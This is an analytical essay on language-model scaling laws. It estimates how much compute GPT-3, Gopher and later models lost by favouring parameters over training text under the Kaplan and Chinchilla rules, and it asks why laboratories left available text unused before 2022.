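The popular claim that GPT-3 needed some 12 times more data is therefore true only for a developer who also has 12 times more compute. Within OpenAI's compute budget, training on 3.7 trillion tokens would have limited the model to 14 billion parameters. Under the refitted constants, that model would have had a slightly higher loss than GPT-3, because it would have been too small for its data by about as much as GPT-3 was too large.

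By the envelope method, a model of PaLM's size needs about 15 times the compute Google used to train PaLM, and a model of Megatron-Turing NLG's size needs about 40 times the compute used to train that one. *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, a personal blog post, also uses the same-size measure for models with more than 500 billion parameters, but its estimate of the missing compute, "several orders of magnitude", is too high.

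The same-size figure is also less certain than it looks. Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.7 trillion tokens for 175 billion parameters in a table, but in their text they give "over 4.2 trillion", with 14 times GPT-3's compute. Their isoFLOP method gives 4.3 trillion and their original loss formula gives 12 trillion. (The compute they print beside the 12 trillion is a tenth of what that many tokens would take, evidently a misprint.) The refitted formula lowers the 12 trillion to 3.1 trillion, so without the original formula the estimates range from 3.1 to 4.3 trillion.

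The same-compute figure changes less, because it depends on the square root of the best ratio. With GPT-3's compute budget, the best amount of training data would be about 720 billion tokens at a ratio of 10 tokens per parameter, and 1.4 trillion at a ratio of 40. GPT-3's data headroom was therefore between about 420 billion and 1.15 trillion tokens, with a central estimate of 720 billion, if OpenAI could have obtained the text. DeepMind already had enough text for Gopher, since the 1.3 trillion tokens that the rule recommends were a little over half of MassiveText.

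### The cost in compute

Nobody trained a 51-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's data, so its advantage has to be calculated. Only the loss formula's terms for limited size and limited data depend on the split. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, GPT-3's terms are

0.059 (size) + 0.132 (data) = 0.191 nats

The same constants put the best split of GPT-3's compute at 53 billion parameters and 0.99 trillion tokens, almost exactly the Chinchilla rule. Its terms are

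0.090 (size) + 0.085 (data) = 0.175 nats

With the better split, the smaller model raises the loss by 0.031 nats and the extra text lowers it by 0.047. GPT-3's split therefore made its loss about 0.016 nats higher than the better split would have.

A model with 41 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens, should match GPT-3's loss with 1.9 × 10^23 operations instead of 3.15 × 10^23, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.64. This estimate comes from the size and data terms in the loss formula. When compute C is split optimally between model size and data, the sum of these terms falls as C^-0.178, where 0.178 is the product of the size and data exponents divided by their sum. GPT-3's sum is 1.093 times the lowest possible for its compute, and raising 1.093 to the power 1/0.178 gives 1.64.

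The table repeats the calculation for the two larger models, and adds the result from the constants that DeepMind originally published:

| Model | Loss added by the split, refitted constants | Compute-equivalent gain, refitted constants | Compute-equivalent gain, published constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.016 nats | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 0.021 nats | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.031 nats | 2.9 | 6.3 |

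Jurassic-1 was almost the same size as GPT-3 and used the same amount of text, so its figures are almost the same too. LaMDA was the exception among the large models of the time. If its developers' figure of 768 billion tokens is right, its split between model size and training text used only about 13 percent more compute than the best split would have needed.

The waste grew with each model because laboratories used their additional compute to make models larger. According to the refitted constants, a model trained with GPT-3's 2020 compute, optimally divided between model size and training text, would have outperformed both Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 1.6 and 2.7 times as much compute. This estimate assumes text and training methods of equal quality, which the laboratories did not have.

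A token-to-parameter ratio 11 times too low wastes only 40 percent of the compute because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the error on a logarithmic scale. Each further doubling of the error therefore wastes more compute than the last.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the waste without collecting more text. With the compute it used for GPT-3, it could have trained a model with 105 billion parameters on a single pass over the 499 billion tokens it already had. By the refitted formula, that model's loss would have been about 0.011 nats lower than GPT-3's, two thirds of the improvement available at the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. The gain might have been smaller in practice, since a single pass would have replaced repeated text from the sources OpenAI rated highest with web pages it rated lower.

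### How far to trust the calculation

The gains for GPT-3 under the two sets of constants differ by almost a factor of two: 3.0 with DeepMind's rounded constants and 1.6 with the refit. Part of the difference comes from rounding, since DeepMind's unrounded constants give 2.4. The refit is more reliable, so 1.6 is the better estimate. Keeping the refitted exponents but moving the best ratio to 10 or 40 tokens per parameter changes the gain to 1.3 or 2.3, respectively.

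The refitted formula could still understate the penalty for models trained on the fewest tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute. They could not explain these losses, and the runs were far smaller than GPT-3. But Megatron-Turing NLG had only 0.5 tokens per parameter, close to the range where the formula failed, so its figure of 2.9 is the least certain in the table.

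Comparisons between trained models are consistent with a modest penalty for using too little data, but they cannot confirm its size. Chinchilla used about two thirds of Megatron-Turing NLG's compute and had less than a seventh of its parameters. It scored 80.8 percent on HellaSwag to the larger model's 80.2, 77.4 to 76.6 on LAMBADA, and 83.7 to 78.2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but trailed by 0.2 points on PIQA. The formula predicts that a smaller model can match a larger one with less compute, but these two models came from different laboratories and differ in much besides how their compute was divided between model size and training data.

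The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's advantage over a model with Jurassic-1's size and amount of training data at 0.034 nats per token, or about 0.012 bits per byte of web text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1 on 16 parts of the Pile. Chinchilla led by 0.002 bits per byte on Common Crawl pages and by 0.342 on old books from Project Gutenberg, but trailed by 0.169 on Ubuntu chat logs. What each laboratory put into its training set evidently mattered far more to these results than how much text it used.

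Training is also only part of a model's cost. Running costs rise in proportion to model size, so GPT-3 costs 3.4 times as much to run as a 51-billion-parameter model, the best size for its training compute. Compared with models of the best size for their own compute, Gopher costs 4.3 times as much to run and Megatron-Turing NLG 6.3 times. The extra cost recurs with each use, and estimating these ratios requires only the best model size, not the disputed constants of the loss formula. For a widely used model, the extra running cost could easily have exceeded the money wasted in training by splitting compute poorly between model size and data.

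### Whether a larger model could make up for the missing text

In 2022, the widely read essay *chinchilla's wild implications*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, drew a stronger conclusion from the formula, that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could beat Chinchilla, however large the model was. If true, laboratories that kept to that amount of data, as was customary, would have been both wasteful and approaching a limit that no amount of compute could overcome.

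The claim is easy to check. In an infinitely large model, the size term disappears and only the data term is left. With DeepMind's published constants, 300 billion tokens give

1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941 nats

and Chinchilla's loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937 nats

Chinchilla beats an infinitely large model by only 0.005 nats, a very small margin for a claim about all possible models. Besiroglu and colleagues list the essay among the works that relied on the badly fitted values. Restoring DeepMind's unrounded exponents, 0.3392 for size and 0.2849 for data, is enough to put the infinitely large model ahead by 0.007 nats. A finite model would still need about 120 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, so the claim would fail in theory but hold in practice.

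Under the refitted constants, matching Chinchilla's loss by training a larger model on 300 billion tokens is also impractical. The data term for that many tokens is 0.132 nats, and Chinchilla's two terms add up to 0.157. The size term would therefore have to be 0.025 nats, which would require a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, four times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG.

The essay was right that training a 2.2-trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would be a poor use of compute. It would take 4 × 10^24 operations, almost seven times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, to reach the same predicted loss. A developer with that much compute would have done far better by training a model of GPT-3's size on about 3.7 trillion tokens. The extra text would have helped a great deal at that scale, but it was not the only possible way to improve the model.

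### Why published estimates are higher

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much compute the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule saved at different budgets. It finds the lowest loss that each scaling law predicts for a given budget, then calculates how much compute the Chinchilla law needs to match the Kaplan law's loss. By this estimate, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM.

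One weakness of the method is that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted their laws to different collections of text, with different tokenizers, so a given loss does not mean the same thing under both. Calculating from PaLM's actual size and data avoids this problem and gives 3.7 with DeepMind's published constants, close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but only 1.7 with the refitted ones. PaLM does better than Megatron-Turing NLG because Google trained it on nearly three times as much text.

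*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a single loss formula to compare Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute between model size and training data with DeepMind's Chinchilla rule. It assumed that DeepMind's published constants were correct. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gain from switching to DeepMind's rule was a factor of 3.7.

The efficiency gained by switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. Within the range that OpenAI had tested, the two rules recommend similar models, and the gain at first shrinks as budgets increase. Beyond that range, the Kaplan rule makes the model grow too fast, so each increase in compute moves the recommended model further from the best split between model size and training data. At large budgets, the gain grows as about the square root of compute. In one reconstruction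 of progress from 2012 to 2023, the new split contributed a factor of 3.7 to a total efficiency gain of 3,360. The move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers contributed a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, the new split accounts for about a sixth of the progress that the reconstruction could explain.

At GPT-3's budget, the full formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of 11, nearly four times the 3.0 that the same constants give for GPT-3 itself. (Their simplified formula for large budgets gives only 5, because it drops a term that still matters at this budget.) The 11 is higher than the 3.0 because they read the Kaplan rule literally, without the adjustment for batch size, and so assume a model with 513 billion parameters and 102 billion tokens, which OpenAI did not build. They acknowledge that they do not know which rule developers followed in practice, and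 say that their calculation is not causal evidence.

OpenAI therefore saved considerable compute by departing from its own rule. On the refitted constants, the literal reading of the rule would have wasted compute by a factor of 5.4, and the standard reading, with 311 billion parameters and 168 billion tokens, by a factor of 2.9. OpenAI chose a smaller model and more text than either reading recommended, which reduced the factor to 1.6. Ho and colleagues take GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter as a sign that laboratories stayed close to the Kaplan rule. Laboratories did broadly follow it, but OpenAI's departure was large enough to nearly halve the factor implied by the standard reading.

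Both the published estimates and the calculations from real models show that the old approach became more wasteful with scale. They differ severalfold on how much it wasted, and the higher figures describe what laboratories would have wasted if they had followed the rule exactly.

### Was it an overhang?

The unused text counts as an overhang only if it allowed a sudden gain. Chinchilla's MMLU score looks like evidence of such a gain, since it passed the forecast for June 2023 more than a year early.

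The forecasts came from a contest that closed at the end of September 2021, in which participants predicted the best MMLU score on four future dates. On average, they predicted 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023, a gain of only about half a point a month. The field was already moving faster than that before DeepMind announced Chinchilla. Gopher, which was trained on no more text than GPT-3, scored 60.0 percent in December 2021, almost three points above the forecast for June 2022.

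Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group organized the contest, compared the predictions with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). Chinchilla's score, still the best in June 2022, was in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution. The contest's software may partly explain this. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, pointed out that it limited how wide a distribution he could enter. He thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that, without the limit, his 90 percent interval would have included the result.

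In a July 2022 follow-up, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt put the usual pace of progress on MMLU at about 1.2 points a month. Chinchilla was published less than four months after Gopher, so the usual pace would have added a little over 4 points, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher. The excess of about 3 points equals less than three months of ordinary progress, and some of it may come from the better optimizer and numerical precision. Publication dates are a crude measure, since laboratories can finish models long before they announce them, but Chinchilla's gain does not look like a break in the trend.

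Gopher's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU was larger than Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, 16 points less than Gopher, although both models processed the same number of tokens and Gopher used only 1.6 times as much compute. By the loss formula, Gopher's extra size reduced the loss by only 0.009 nats. Most of the 16 points must have come from something outside the formula, perhaps DeepMind's choice of text, more than a quarter of which was books. Test scores can therefore rise a lot for reasons unrelated to how compute is split between model size and data, so the 7.6 points are a poor measure of what the unused text was worth.

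The greater surprise in the same contest was the result on MATH, a set of competition problems. Forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, scored 50.3. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, which made it too large by the Chinchilla rule. Tens of billions of tokens of mathematical text, along with several other changes, raised the MATH score more than a trillion tokens of general text had raised the MMLU score.

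Compute-equivalent gains are a better guide to the size of the overhang. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given loss about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the gain GPT-3 missed through its split of compute between parameters and data, a factor of 1.6 under the refitted constants, equals about 6 months of ordinary progress. Megatron-Turing NLG's factor of 2.9 equals about 13 months. DeepMind's published constants give 13 months for GPT-3 and 22 for Megatron-Turing NLG. The 22-month figure corresponds to a gain nearly as large as that from the move to transformers, which Ho and colleagues put at a factor of about 7, but both refitted factors are well below that.

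This part of the gain required no additional text or compute, and it did arrive suddenly. DeepMind already had both and only had to divide the compute differently and train one model. In that limited sense there was an overhang, equal to between several months and two years of progress, depending on the model and the constants.

For GPT-3, the best split of the original compute budget between parameters and training tokens lowers the refitted loss by 0.016 nats. Keeping the model at 175 billion parameters and training it on 3.7 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.079 nats, five times as much, but takes 12 times the compute. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for leading models doubled about every six months. At that pace, a 12-fold increase would have taken almost two years. For a model of Megatron-Turing NLG's size, the wait would have been closer to three years.

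The text for such runs might have already existed, but laboratories could use it only as fast as their budgets grew, so it could not produce a jump in scores. Scores continued to climb at roughly the old pace. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the best MMLU result by June 2023 was GPT-4's 86.4 percent. That was 19 points above Chinchilla's result fifteen months earlier, a gain of about 1.3 points a month. GPT-4's score was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, which he made in July 2022, when he already knew Chinchilla's result.

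The new rule mattered more for these later budgets than for existing models. A laboratory that had spent 12 times GPT-3's compute and kept to 300 billion tokens would have built a model with 2.1 trillion parameters. By the refitted constants, that model would have used 6.6 times as much compute as the best split between parameters and tokens would need to reach the same loss, compared with 1.6 times for GPT-3.

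## Was the unused text recognized at the time?

Between 2017 and early 2022, researchers knew that the web and libraries held far more text than they were training on, and Google and DeepMind had already collected trillions of tokens of it. Most large laboratories underestimated how much that text was worth compared with a bigger model. A few results published before OpenAI built GPT-3 had favored training on more text. Two of them would have led OpenAI to divide its compute better between model size and training text, but they came from small experiments, and little about them in 2020 suggested they were more reliable than OpenAI's scaling laws.

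### The text that researchers knew about

Well before GPT-3, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google wrote in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. They had not reached that scale but thought more hardware would get them there. Their design activates only a small part of the network for each token, so a trillion-parameter model would have needed much less compute than one built like GPT-3. Rae and colleagues mention a language model from 2007 that was built from two trillion tokens. It was an n-gram model, which stores statistics on short sequences of words and needs far less compute per token than a neural network does.

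By late 2019, anyone with a large cluster could extract several hundred billion tokens from the web in a day. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook published software for cleaning Common Crawl's monthly snapshots (*CCNet*, 2019). It removes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70 percent of the text, sorts pages by language and scores each page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia. Processing the February 2019 snapshot took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores and yielded 532 billion English tokens. Common Crawl had released about 60 snapshots by then, and Wenzek and colleagues reported little overlap between them. Processing them all at that speed would have taken a little over three weeks.

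The 532 billion tokens included a lot of poor text, and some duplicates remained because the software compared each page with only about 3 percent of the snapshot. But researchers already treated English web text as plentiful. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the same archive for translated sentences, used ten snapshots for other languages and only one for English. Komatsuzaki wrote in *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) that the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train GPT-2 would not be hard to enlarge, given how many pages the internet has.

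OpenAI's published figure for the size of Common Crawl was too low. Brown and colleagues, citing Google's T5 paper, gave it as nearly a trillion words, but by Facebook's count two or three monthly snapshots held that much English. OpenAI also seems to have started from only part of the archive. It took 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 snapshots, while Wenzek and colleagues found 20 to 30 terabytes of uncompressed text in each snapshot, or about 1,000 terabytes in all 41. Compression is unlikely to explain this roughly twentyfold difference, since it usually shrinks text only severalfold.

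Even the low figure, nearly a trillion words, is more than the trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends for GPT-3's compute, since a token is shorter than a word. Brown and colleagues' stated reservation was about quality, because they had found that unfiltered or lightly filtered versions of Common Crawl tended to be worse than curated collections.

Five months after GPT-3, Google published a better count. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, processed all 71 snapshots then available and kept 6.3 trillion tokens in 101 languages, 2.7 trillion of them English. They needed so many snapshots only because some languages are scarce online; one had been enough for C4, Google's earlier English collection. Their filters removed lines that recurred across documents and dropped any page with fewer than three long lines of text. Multiplying Facebook's 532 billion by 60 would greatly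 overstate the usable text, since it gives more than ten times this English total. The English total is still nine times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

In July 2020, Andy Jones estimated in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that the world's 130 million books alone would contain more than 10 trillion words, and wrote that gathering enough text should be easy "once you've decided it's a useful thing".

### The text that laboratories had already collected

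OpenAI had 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 and used about half of them. Google trained each version of mT5 on about a trillion tokens, at most a sixth of the collection it had built for the purpose. DeepMind's surplus was larger still. It had assembled MassiveText, the English dataset behind Gopher, by November 2020, more than a year before it presented the model. The token counts and sampling proportions that Rae and colleagues list show how much of each part Gopher processed:

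| Part of MassiveText | Tokens held | Tokens Gopher processed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 144 billion | 28% |
| Books | 560 billion | 81 billion | 14% |
| C4 (web pages) | 182 billion | 30 billion | 16% |
| News | 676 billion | 30 billion | 4% |
| GitHub (code) | 422 billion | 9 billion | 2% |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 6 billion | 150% |

DeepMind's usable surplus was smaller than the total of 2.35 trillion tokens suggests. The team had tuned the proportions of its sources for the best performance on downstream tasks, and the best mixture took 48 percent of its text from MassiveWeb. With that mixture, DeepMind would have run out of new MassiveWeb pages after training on 1.05 trillion tokens. Unless it changed the mixture or repeated some pages, it therefore had about 3.5 times as much text as Gopher used, not nearly eight times as much. The new rule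 required somewhat more than that for Chinchilla, so DeepMind changed the mixture slightly and went through MassiveWeb 1.24 times.

DeepMind had much more text than this. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), released in the same month as the Gopher paper, described a multilingual version of MassiveText with 5 trillion tokens. English books made up 3.4 trillion of these, in 20 million documents, compared with 4 million book documents in the version Gopher used. The two versions use different tokenizers, so their token counts are not exactly comparable. These books could have supplied more than twice as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on, though a model trained almost entirely on books might have done worse on other kinds of text.

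Borgeaud and colleagues used the collection as a searchable database for their model, RETRO, which looks up passages similar to what it has just read and uses them to predict what comes next. In testing, the database held 1.75 trillion tokens and included only 4 percent of the books. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters, and its predictions improved as the database grew. The researchers presented this as an alternative to "increasing the size of the model and training on more data". So DeepMind researchers did see value in trillions of tokens in 2021, as text for a model to search. Borgeaud and Hoffmann, first and third on RETRO's author list, went on to lead the Chinchilla study, which they presented three months later.

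### Early results that favored data

In 2019, many researchers credited progress in language models to bigger datasets. Wenzek and colleagues wrote that the steady improvement of these models was "mainly driven by increasing the size of the pre-training corpora". Experimental evidence also suggested that data should grow faster than model size.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained language models, mostly LSTMs, on subsets of a billion-word dataset ranging from 0.1 to 40 percent of the whole. For each subset, they searched for the network that best predicted held-out text. For two-layer LSTMs, the best size grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of text, so doubling the model's size required 2.7 times as much data. They concluded that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate.

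If the number of passes over the text stays the same, the Baidu team's exponent means that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.41 and the amount of text as C^0.59. This is much nearer to the Chinchilla rule than to the Kaplan rule. However, the team had asked which model best fits a given amount of text, without limiting the compute, so the best split of a fixed budget could have been quite different.

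In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used these results to forecast how much larger datasets and models would have to be to reach the accuracy that experts wanted in translation, speech recognition, image classification and language modeling. Datasets would have to grow between 33 and 971 times, and models between 6.6 and 456 times, with language needing the most data. In their rough example, the best language models that predict whole words had about a billion parameters for a billion words, and 100 times as much text would need a model of only about 23 billion parameters.

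Kaplan and colleagues knew both Baidu papers, described them as perhaps the closest work to their own, and noted the conflict with the 2017 results.

Komatsuzaki came closer to the question the Chinchilla study later addressed. In 2019, the usual practice was to train on a modest dataset many times. By Komatsuzaki's count, BERT had trained for 40 passes over its text and GPT-2 for either 20 or 100. One experiment compared two transformers with 45 million parameters each. The first made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the second made one pass over 450 million. With fresh text, which was nearly free to collect, the second model reached the first's best loss in 20,000 updates instead of 65,000, a 3.3-fold speedup.

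Komatsuzaki then asked how large the model should be when total compute is fixed and no text repeats. From the learning curves of models with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters, Komatsuzaki estimated that the best ratio was between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and chose 5, roughly the geometric mean. A constant ratio means that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, which is the scaling that the Chinchilla paper reported almost three years later. Komatsuzaki also noted that the compute required would rise with the square of the length of training. But Komatsuzaki assumed that the ratio would stay constant and did not test it over a range of compute budgets.

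The ratio of 5 tokens per parameter was also an argument for larger models at the time. Komatsuzaki calculated that BERT had processed 340 tokens per parameter and GPT-2 at least 106. With enough new text to avoid repeats, the same compute would have been better used to train larger models for less time. A few months later, Kaplan and colleagues also recommended larger models, but went much further in that direction.

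### What the earlier rules would have recommended for GPT-3

Nobody applied the Baidu or Komatsuzaki results to GPT-3's budget in 2020, but the calculation is simple. The Baidu row in the table below starts from a billion parameters for a billion words, uses the growth rate in the 2019 example, and assumes 0.75 words per token and a single pass over the text. The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla formula to compare GPT-3's compute with the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens.

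| Rule or model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, as a multiple of what the best split needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsuzaki | June 2019 | 102 billion | 512 billion | 1.2 |
| Baidu (Hestness and colleagues) | September 2019 | 73 billion | 720 billion | 1.0 |
| Kaplan rule, standard reading | January 2020 | 311 billion | 168 billion | 2.9 |
| GPT-3 as built | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
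| Chinchilla rule | March 2022 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 |

Both rules from 2019 do better than the Kaplan rule and OpenAI's actual choice. Komatsuzaki's rule even fits the text that OpenAI had, since it gives 512 billion tokens, just over one pass through the 499 billion available.

The Baidu result is partly luck, because it starts from a round number for LSTMs and GPT-3's budget is hundreds of times beyond the datasets those networks had used. Komatsuzaki's largest model had 128 million parameters. The table shows that better advice had been published and that OpenAI could have obtained all or nearly all the text it called for, but not that anyone in 2020 could have known which advice was better.

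### How readers understood OpenAI's scaling laws

OpenAI's first scaling paper warned about data in its section on the point where two of its laws contradict each other. Some readers took the warning seriously. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Jones assumed, apparently from this section, that the text a model needs rises with the square root of compute, and calculated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would require 10 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 32 trillion. Jones had roughly the right exponent but started from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, as if that had been the right amount for GPT-3. In the essay, Jones used the estimate to check whether text would run out and didn't consider whether GPT-3 should have been a smaller model.

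One forum reader replied to Jones that GPT-3 was already close to the limit in OpenAI's paper, so a much larger successor would be constrained by data, not compute. After OpenAI's second scaling paper, another forum writer explained its argument at length and expected developers to start putting more of their additional compute into data soon after GPT-3. Both predicted the direction well, but the second writer badly underestimated how much text was available. He or she mistook the 410 billion tokens left after OpenAI's filtering for the whole of Common Crawl, and concluded that text data could not grow by many orders of magnitude and that GPT-3's successor would also have to learn from images and other media.

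The more common reaction was to call for larger models. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay first published in 2020 and since revised, the blogger Gwern describes GPT-3's training set as "tiny data" that would fit on a laptop and points out that training covered only about half of it. Gwern nevertheless recommends going on to trillions of parameters, which he thought was affordable with thousands of chips. He draws no conclusion from the unused text about how to divide compute between model size and training data.

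Most of the discussion under *Are we in an AI overhang?* was also about whether other laboratories would scale up at all. One commenter argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had not built anything like GPT-3 because they did not believe that simple methods would keep improving with size. Another expected Google to release a trillion-parameter model that year. The ratio of text to parameters probably seemed minor while people were still arguing about whether to use a hundred times more compute.

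### Why the text stayed unused

Laboratories may have left the text unused because they did not know about it, because practical barriers kept them from using it, or because they underestimated its value.

The explanation that laboratories did not know how much text was available fits the evidence worst. A laboratory that thought text was scarce would have used everything it had collected, and OpenAI, Google and DeepMind each left at least half of their text unused. Some outside observers believed that the supply was nearly exhausted, and OpenAI's published figure for Common Crawl was too low, but these mistakes do not explain why laboratories left text unused after cleaning and storing it.

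The most serious practical barrier to using more text was the need to filter it, because text quality affects how well models perform. Wenzek and colleagues trained word representations on English pages sorted into three grades by their similarity to Wikipedia. Accuracy on an analogy test was 77.9 percent with the most similar pages and 62.0 percent with the least similar. Rae and colleagues found that successive stages of filtering improved the models trained on the filtered text. OpenAI might therefore have feared that a trillion tokens of weaker text would help less than 300 billion tokens of its best text.

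However, a laboratory could have collected more text without lowering its standards much. The best third of Facebook's English snapshot came to roughly 180 billion tokens, so six snapshots would have given about a trillion, if they overlapped as little as Wenzek and colleagues reported. Facebook's software was public six months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Filtering also cannot explain DeepMind's choice, because its text was already clean.

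Long training runs were another worry. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues warned that some large models would need months or years of computing that could not run in parallel, and the 2019 follow-up estimated that reaching its targets would take decades to centuries on the systems of the day. But other teams had already completed runs much longer than GPT-3's. Xue and colleagues trained mT5 for a million updates on a trillion tokens, and noted that Facebook's XLM-R, a multilingual model with at most 550 million parameters, had processed about six times as many tokens. GPT-3 took roughly 94,000 updates, and training it on a trillion tokens with the same batch size would have taken about 320,000, less than a third of mT5's million.

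With a fixed amount of compute, training on more text does not have to take longer. A 51-billion-parameter model needs 3.4 times as many updates as GPT-3 did, but each update takes 3.4 times fewer operations. If the chips work as efficiently on the smaller model, both runs take the same time.

Memory limits should have led laboratories to train smaller models on more text. Hestness and colleagues had predicted that large language models would exceed the memory of existing chips by 8 to 100 times, and they did. Gopher's parameters and the running averages that its optimizer kept for each of them took up 2.5 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Each core of DeepMind's processors had 16 gibibytes of memory, so storing all this data took at least 160 cores. The smaller model that the Chinchilla rule recommends for the same compute would have needed fewer than 40.

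Cost was a barrier to testing the rule, but not to using the text. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and they said that training the model again was infeasible because of the cost. A laboratory that could not afford to repeat a run to fix a known bug was not going to repeat it at a third of the size to test the rule.

The third explanation, that laboratories underestimated the value of text, has direct support. Brown and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 both attributed the low token counts to OpenAI's scaling laws, and neither group gave a shortage of text as the reason.

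DeepMind's own behavior is the best test of whether the unused text was recognized at the time. Gopher and Chinchilla drew on essentially the same collection of text, with small changes to the mixture, and used similar amounts of compute. After revising its estimate of the best split of compute between model size and training data, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 4.7 times as many tokens as Gopher. It did this without discovering a new source of text, inventing a better filter or finding a way to run longer jobs.

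Researchers accepted that more text could help, but mistakenly believed that a larger model would help more for the same compute. Their experiments made this belief hard to correct. Within each of the GPT-3, Gopher and mT5 families, every model processed the same amount of text, so comparing them could show only the benefit of size. Even Xue and colleagues, whose largest model had 77 tokens per parameter, concluded that their results highlighted "the importance of model capacity".

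Google's practice shows that the belief was not universal, since T5, mT5 and LaMDA all processed far more text than GPT-3 did. T5 and mT5 learn by filling in gaps in a text, and their developers may not have seen them as comparable to GPT-3. Google already knew that a trillion-token run was possible but, as far as its publications show, had not worked out that a model like GPT-3 should be trained on that much text.

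### How much can one blame them?

Some papers from 2017 to 2020 turned out to be right, but researchers at the time had to choose among many recommendations without knowing which would last. OpenAI's looked the strongest because Kaplan and colleagues had studied transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Komatsuzaki's largest, and had asked directly how to split a compute budget. The Baidu results came from an older kind of network and addressed a different question.

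Even someone who trusted Komatsuzaki would not have seen an obvious error in GPT-3. His experiments allowed for 1.8 to 11.5 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3, at 1.7, was just below that range. Its results were also better than almost anyone had expected and continued the trend in OpenAI's scaling laws.

The mistake also did little harm at first. The split added 0.016 nats to GPT-3's loss, which nobody could have noticed without training a second model for comparison.

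That defense weakens with each later model. For Megatron-Turing NLG the ratio was only 0.5, well below Komatsuzaki's range. There were two published reasons to check the split again before using so much compute. OpenAI's laws would eventually conflict with each other, and Baidu had reported the opposite result. Small-scale experiments would have been a way to check the split with little compute.

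## What happened to the unused text after 2022?

Developers began training on much more text within a year of the Chinchilla study. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and in April 2024 it released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. A large part of the text for such models was already in public web archives when OpenAI built GPT-3. But following the Chinchilla rule also required much more text, and researchers soon began to forecast a shortage.

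### The training sets that followed

Google announced PaLM a week after DeepMind presented Chinchilla, so the new rule came too late to affect it. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) explain in *PaLM* that they stopped training at 780 billion tokens because parts of their collection would have begun to repeat, and they did not know how much repeated text would help so large a model. Google had gathered 6.3 trillion tokens for mT5 two years earlier, so PaLM was limited by the collection prepared for it, not by how much text Google could get.

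Later developers prepared much larger collections. These are the figures that the developers themselves have published:

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | Meta | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
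| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 370 |

The number of training tokens grew about 50-fold in the three years from PaLM to Llama 4 Scout, after hardly growing in the two years before PaLM.

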